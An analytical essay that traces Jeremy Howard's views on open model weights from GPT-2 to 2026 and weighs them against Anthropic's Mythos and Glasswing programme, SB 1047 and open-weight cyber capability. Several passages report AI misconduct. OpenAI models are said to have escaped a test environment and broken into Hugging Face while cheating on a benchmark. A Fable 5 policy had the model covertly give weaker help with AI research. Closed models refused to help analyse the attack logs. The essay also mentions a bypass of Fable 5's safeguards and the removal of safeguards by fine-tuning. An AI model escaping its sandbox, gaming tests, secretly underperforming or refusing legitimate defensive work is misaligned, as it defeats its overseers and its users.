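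A detector with 95% accuracy can also raise mostly false alarms when few comments are machine-written. Suppose machines write 1% of the comments on a website, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. Out of 10,000 comments, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 495 real ones, so about five in six of the flagged comments would be genuine. Short texts are harder to classify. Accuracy passed 90% only at around 70 words, and many comments are shorter than that.

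A platform can do better by looking at groups of accounts, and it doesn't need a copy of the generator to do so. Middlebury's researchers found that Grover missed most text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 but almost never flagged human writing, so flagging even 1 or 2% of a network's posts was grounds for suspicion. Platforms also use information unrelated to the wording, such as how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address. Solaiman and colleagues expected such information to matter more over time, because a good enough generator would produce text with the same statistical patterns as human writing.

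### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in circumstances that fit the security comparison much better. It announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It offered the model to eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use.

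The flaws this time were zero-days in the strict sense. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use it to crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Another flaw had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Each flaw had a vendor who could patch it, and Anthropic described only those that had already been patched. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that conceals the details of a flaw but lets Anthropic prove later that it knew them. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* contrasts this with 2019, when OpenAI had no comparable findings to support its decision.

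The early results support part of what Howard wrote about defence. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. At one bank, the model helped to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email and made spoof phone calls. Defenders gained from having the same tool as a potential attacker, but they used it as an online service, through Anthropic or cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and did not need the weights.

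Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) raises a reasonable objection to this arrangement. It argues that organisations with sensitive code should generally not send it to an outside AI provider, and that open models let them work behind their own firewalls. This is a stronger argument for open weights than any Howard made in 2019, because it explains why access through a website is not enough. It applies much more to hospitals and banks than to people trying to spot fake comments.

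Finding flaws was easier than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but many projects depend on volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic pointed out that most of the 90 days still remained and that it had probably missed some patches. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. After five months, the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic's public records did not add up to the 421 fixes it claimed. So even where flaws can be patched, a head start helps only to the extent that maintainers can finish the work in time.

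### Who gets the head start

Schneier and David Lie had raised a different problem in April in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. They accepted that giving the largest vendors early access was sensible and resembled the disclosure security researchers had long asked for, but objected that about fifty companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community. An attacker who understood medical devices or industrial control systems might use such a model against software that Anthropic's own engineers did not know how to check. Schneier and Lie also objected to a private company deciding whose infrastructure to defend first.

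This is close to Howard's belief in defence by everyone affected, but Schneier and Lie did not conclude that Anthropic should publish the model. They wanted access for academics and specialists, independent audits, and more data on matters such as false alarms. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), many in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. This partly addressed the complaint about who was left out, though Anthropic still chose which organisations to include.

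On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Separate AI systems detect requests about hacking and some other dangerous subjects and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model without the restrictions on security work. Three days later, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Amazon told the White House about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew both models. Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

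Nobody could have withdrawn GPT-2 after November 2019, because anyone could keep a copy of the weights. A patch makes a published software flaw harmless to everyone who installs it, and a company can correct or switch off a model that it hosts, but neither remedy works on weights that people have already downloaded.

### How much time a delay can buy

A laboratory that withholds a model gains time only until somebody else publishes an equivalent. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated in mid-2026 that the leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The US government's evaluators at CAISI judged the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as good at hacking as a Claude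 model from February. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months.

The lag is shorter for general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. AISI treats the same gap as time in which defenders can prepare, so some critics go too far when they take figures like these to mean that restricting access is pointless, as Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* does in its title. AISI also warns that its figures do not predict how soon open models will match a leap as large as Mythos Preview. The developers of open models can lengthen the gap themselves. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top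 US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

A few months can be more than enough time to fix a serious software flaw, if someone is available to do it. But the convention of waiting after a patch is becoming riskier. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes that were public but had not yet reached Firefox's users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Vendors could once assume that attackers would need time to work backwards from a fix to the flaw. If an open-weight model can do that cheaply, vendors have to get patches to users much faster.

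The people who had to prepare for GPT-2 got a similar amount of time but had no list of flaws to fix, so it is much harder to say what a longer delay would have achieved. The clearest gain was in detecting generated text, and most of that came from OpenAI publishing the model's output, which it could have done in February.

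## Howard's later case for open weights, compared with the 2019 post

Howard gave no verdict on GPT-2 in 2019, but he took a firm position in 2023, when legislators were considering rules for building large models. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued against most of these rules. "Dislightenment" is his word for undoing the Enlightenment by giving power back to a small elite.

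The essay grew out of a review of the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. Many of the paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for the most capable models and a public authority to enforce them, possibly through licences to build or release such models. Yo Shavit, who co-wrote the white paper, helped Howard sharpen his criticism of it, and Jack Clark commented on a draft of the essay.

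### The argument against licensing

Howard started from the premise that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe in itself. He compared such a model to a computer or a pen, whose maker can't guarantee that no one will use it for blackmail. If the law requires such a guarantee, a developer can comply only by keeping the weights private and offering a narrow service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

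The company's own staff would still have the full model. They could fine-tune it, study its inner workings and use it to build the next one, while customers could only send it questions. Howard expected this gap to grow, because better AI helps people build better AI. Anyone who cared about money or power would then want the weights. Some would steal them through bribery or blackmail, and others would train their own model for about $100 million, his estimate of the cost of GPT-4. Hundreds of companies and most governments could afford that. People who could not afford to train a model and would not steal one would be left out. He had made much the same argument about GPT-2, though the training cost then was a thousandth as much.

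Howard's case for open weights was meant for a future in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. If progress stalled, he thought licensing would be unnecessary but tolerable. Either way, he preferred to regulate what people do with models. Anyone who caused harm with a model would be liable, but its maker generally would not. Companies would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and some connections would need safety checks first. Governments could also secure dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA.

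The weak point is the step from "nobody can guarantee safety" to "nobody can tell safe models from dangerous ones". GPT-2 would be useless to someone designing a biological weapon, however they fine-tuned it. A regulator could test models for dangerous abilities and restrict only those that have them, without requiring a guarantee against every misuse. Howard's proposal to secure DNA printers also goes beyond punishing misuse, since it would apply before anyone had done harm with them. He defended this as a much smaller and less invasive job than restricting the world's computers. That defence is reasonable, but it gives up the principle that society should leave general-purpose tools alone.

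### What Howard kept from the 2019 post

Late in the essay, Howard brought up his GPT-2 post and reprinted the four recommendations it had taken from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. He praised their humility and complained that OpenAI had since moved from outreach towards control. He did not mention that he had once counted breathing room as a benefit of withholding GPT-2, or that he had admitted not knowing whether OpenAI should release it.

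He also drew a different lesson from computer security. In 2019 he took it to be that people should be helped to prepare before a flaw is published, but by 2023 he took it to be that "security through obscurity" is ineffective and dangerous. The two lessons are compatible, because coordinated disclosure keeps a flaw secret only for a limited time. But the essay's account of the 2019 post leaves out that Howard had used computer security as a reason to wait.

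### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Howard applied these ideas to a bill. SB 1047, by the Californian state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to test them for extreme hazards, install safeguards, and be able to shut them down. Howard by then ran Answer.AI, a research company, but wrote to the bill's authors in a personal capacity. In the letter, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024), he objected that only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make general-purpose tools if the makers were liable for what users did.

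In June, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) distinguished more precisely between building a model and using one. *Release* means giving other people the weights and code. *Deployment* means running a system that uses them, for customers or inside the company that trained the model. Weights are a list of numbers and do nothing until someone runs them, so Howard wanted the law to cover only deployment. Such a law would have been stricter in one respect than a rule about release, because it would have applied to a laboratory's private use of its own model.

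He also thought the bill had a serious drafting problem. It defined an AI model as a system whose outputs can influence its surroundings. A base model, which is trained only to predict missing words, does not obviously fit that definition, so Howard concluded that the bill covered hardly any large models. (In April he had complained that its definition of covered models was too broad.) Two days later, Howard (2024) reported in *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* that, according to a legislative committee, the wording came from another bill, AB 2885, whose drafters had combined existing definitions of AI *systems*. He took this as support for his proposal. It does explain the awkward wording, but Wiener plainly meant his own bill to cover models.

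The correction also contains Howard's frankest concession about open weights. In the earlier article, he had written that regulating only deployment would not harm safety. In the correction, he wrote that it would prevent accidents by well-meaning people but not deliberate harm by a bad actor. Releasing models would put the full technology in the hands of more "good guys" and more "bad guys", and he called the choice between access and control a matter of values. The choice does depend partly on values, but it also depends on how much harm the additional "bad guys" could do with a given model, a factual question he left open.

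Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Howard's alternative was to regulate finished systems, but a comment on Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* pointed out that such regulation may come too late if people can already download the weights and modify them.

### The call for American open models

In August 2025 Howard signed *Towards fully open models for US research & industry*, a text from The ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project. The text, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert launched, warns that Chinese companies have overtaken American ones in open models, and that researchers and businesses will depend on China if the United States does not respond. Howard had given a similar warning about SB 1047. Miles Brundage, who had by then left OpenAI, also signed the text.

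The ATOM text undermines one of Howard's arguments from 2023. He had written that governments could not enforce limits on the computing power used for training, because volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet, and that only surveillance of everyone's computers would stop them. But The ATOM Project asked for several laboratories with at least 10,000 leading-edge GPUs each, and warned that spreading the money over many small projects would not produce leading models. If that is right, a government could largely enforce such limits by watching a few very large data centres. Howard's signature does not commit him to every sentence, but the call makes sense only if volunteers with gaming computers can't train leading models.

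### The June 2026 thread

In June 2026, Howard returned to the choices of a single laboratory. Anthropic had just published *When AI builds itself*, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In *6/4*, mtslive (2026) quoted the company as writing that slowing AI development would likely be good if there were an effective way to do it. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5 with limits on hacking and on helping people develop frontier models, the most advanced models.

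In a Twitter thread, Howard (2026) proposed what he called an easy way to slow self-improvement. The laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, and everyone else should have access to it. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its best model for such research while promising to "sabotage" others who tried. He said he did not want to slow self-improvement himself and would rather "open it up and democratize it as much as possible".

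The accusation was mostly accurate when he made it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety document for the model, describes extensive internal use before release, including research on ways to steer models. On the charge of sabotage, Willison (2026) quoted the original policy in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Under that policy, Fable 5 would give less effective help with some AI work without telling the user. The policy was narrower than the thread suggests, because it targeted work such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips, and Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

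Anthropic soon dropped the secrecy. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company apologized after complaints from open-source researchers and from safety experts who usually side with it. Flagged requests now go to Claude Opus 4.8, as requests about hacking do, and the user sees a notice. "Sabotage" no longer describes this well, but the imbalance Howard objected to remains. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, wanted the company to drop these refusals altogether.

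Under Howard's proposal, the frontier could still advance, because a rival slightly behind the leader could use the leader's model to build a better one. He was wrong to write that it would stop "by definition". The rule would stop the leader from pulling further ahead, which suits his aim of spreading power much better than the aim of slowing down. The proposal also doesn't address the reason Anthropic gave for its limits, that other developers might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. A company that believes this has no reason to give those developers its best research tool, though the belief is convenient for a company that sells AI.

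### Whether Howard changed his mind

| | 2019 post | Writing since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should one laboratory publish one model? | Mostly, should the law restrict building or releasing models? |
| Main danger | A foreign power running a disinformation campaign | A few companies or governments controlling very powerful AI |
| Delay | Useful, because people can prepare | Legislators should wait; little about delaying a release |
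| Defenders | Everyone affected | Society at large, including specialists who share their work |
| Confidence | No verdict | Firmly against licensing and for open models |

One reading is that Howard changed his mind. In 2019 he thought a delay was good and hesitated to endorse release without warning. By 2023 he was calling the attempt to control the use of AI "pointless and ineffective", and when he cited his old post he left out the part that supported waiting. In the 2026 thread he went further and opposed slowing down even for AI that improves itself.

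The other reading is that Howard was answering a different question each time. A laboratory that holds back a model for a few months can still publish it, while a licensing law could keep open developers out for good, so someone can favour the short delay and oppose the law without contradiction. Howard never says in the later texts that a laboratory must publish its weights on the day it finishes training. He wrote that open source still "requires care" and added in a footnote that developers should consider ethics and impact. His main argument for openness, that defence works better when everyone affected can take part, was already in the 2019 post.

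The second reading fits what he wrote about the law, but it doesn't explain why he stopped seeing delay as useful. His 2023 argument about AI helping to build AI suggests a reason. GPT-2 could not help OpenAI make GPT-3, so OpenAI gained little by withholding it for nine months. A model that speeds up research gives its owner an advantage while nobody else has it. In another footnote, Howard complained that OpenAI would have had more than a year's head start in adapting GPT-4. He could therefore have kept his view of GPT-2 while thinking delay a bad idea for later models, though he never said so.

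His confidence is harder to justify. In 2023 he told legislators "We have time", citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%, but three years later he was arguing about who should be allowed to use AI to build better AI.

### Objections to open weights

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects that a developer can't revoke or update weights after releasing them, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Supporters of open weights accept this, including in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August. Howard's closest reply is that centralised power is also hard to undo. He cited an article on leaded petrol, which stayed on sale for decades because it was profitable. This is a fair warning about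 licensing, but legislators can repeal a bad law. For any single model, waiting leaves more options than publishing does.

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made a broader case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They argued that users can remove a model's safeguards once they have the weights, and that the balance may shift towards attackers as models improve. Howard himself gave an example of safeguards being removed. Developers had fine-tuned the Chinese model Qwen 2 for about 0.03% of its original training time to make Dolphin, which gave uncensored answers about Taiwan and the detention of Uyghurs. Howard welcomed the end of the censorship, but the same method can remove a model's refusal to help with weapons.

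On the balance between attack and defence, Howard replied that most people are not "Bad Guys", and that society would be safer if leading experts on security and biological weapons could study the best models and share their work. This is more convincing than his 2019 comparison with Wikipedia, because he names people who could defend against attacks. But a laboratory can give such experts access without publishing the weights, as Seger and colleagues recommended. The danger has also grown. Anthropic judged that the less restricted Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. If the weights were published, anyone could remove the model's safeguards.

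Howard also assumed that defenders would benefit at least as much as attackers from having the same tools. But in September 2026, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Nobody had yet seen attacks rise as fast as software makers were issuing patches. Two months later, the Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers.

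This is the best evidence so far that criminals benefit from open weights, though the resellers show that keeping weights private would not have stopped all of it. The attackers exploited known kinds of weakness, and AI let them do it faster and more cheaply. OpenAI had feared that GPT-2 would have a similar effect on spam and fake news.

An incident that July supports Howard's argument. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack, Axios reports, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so the company used open models it could run itself. An AI company can lift such restrictions for defenders it has already approved, as Anthropic does for its Glasswing partners, but it can't know in advance who will need an exemption.
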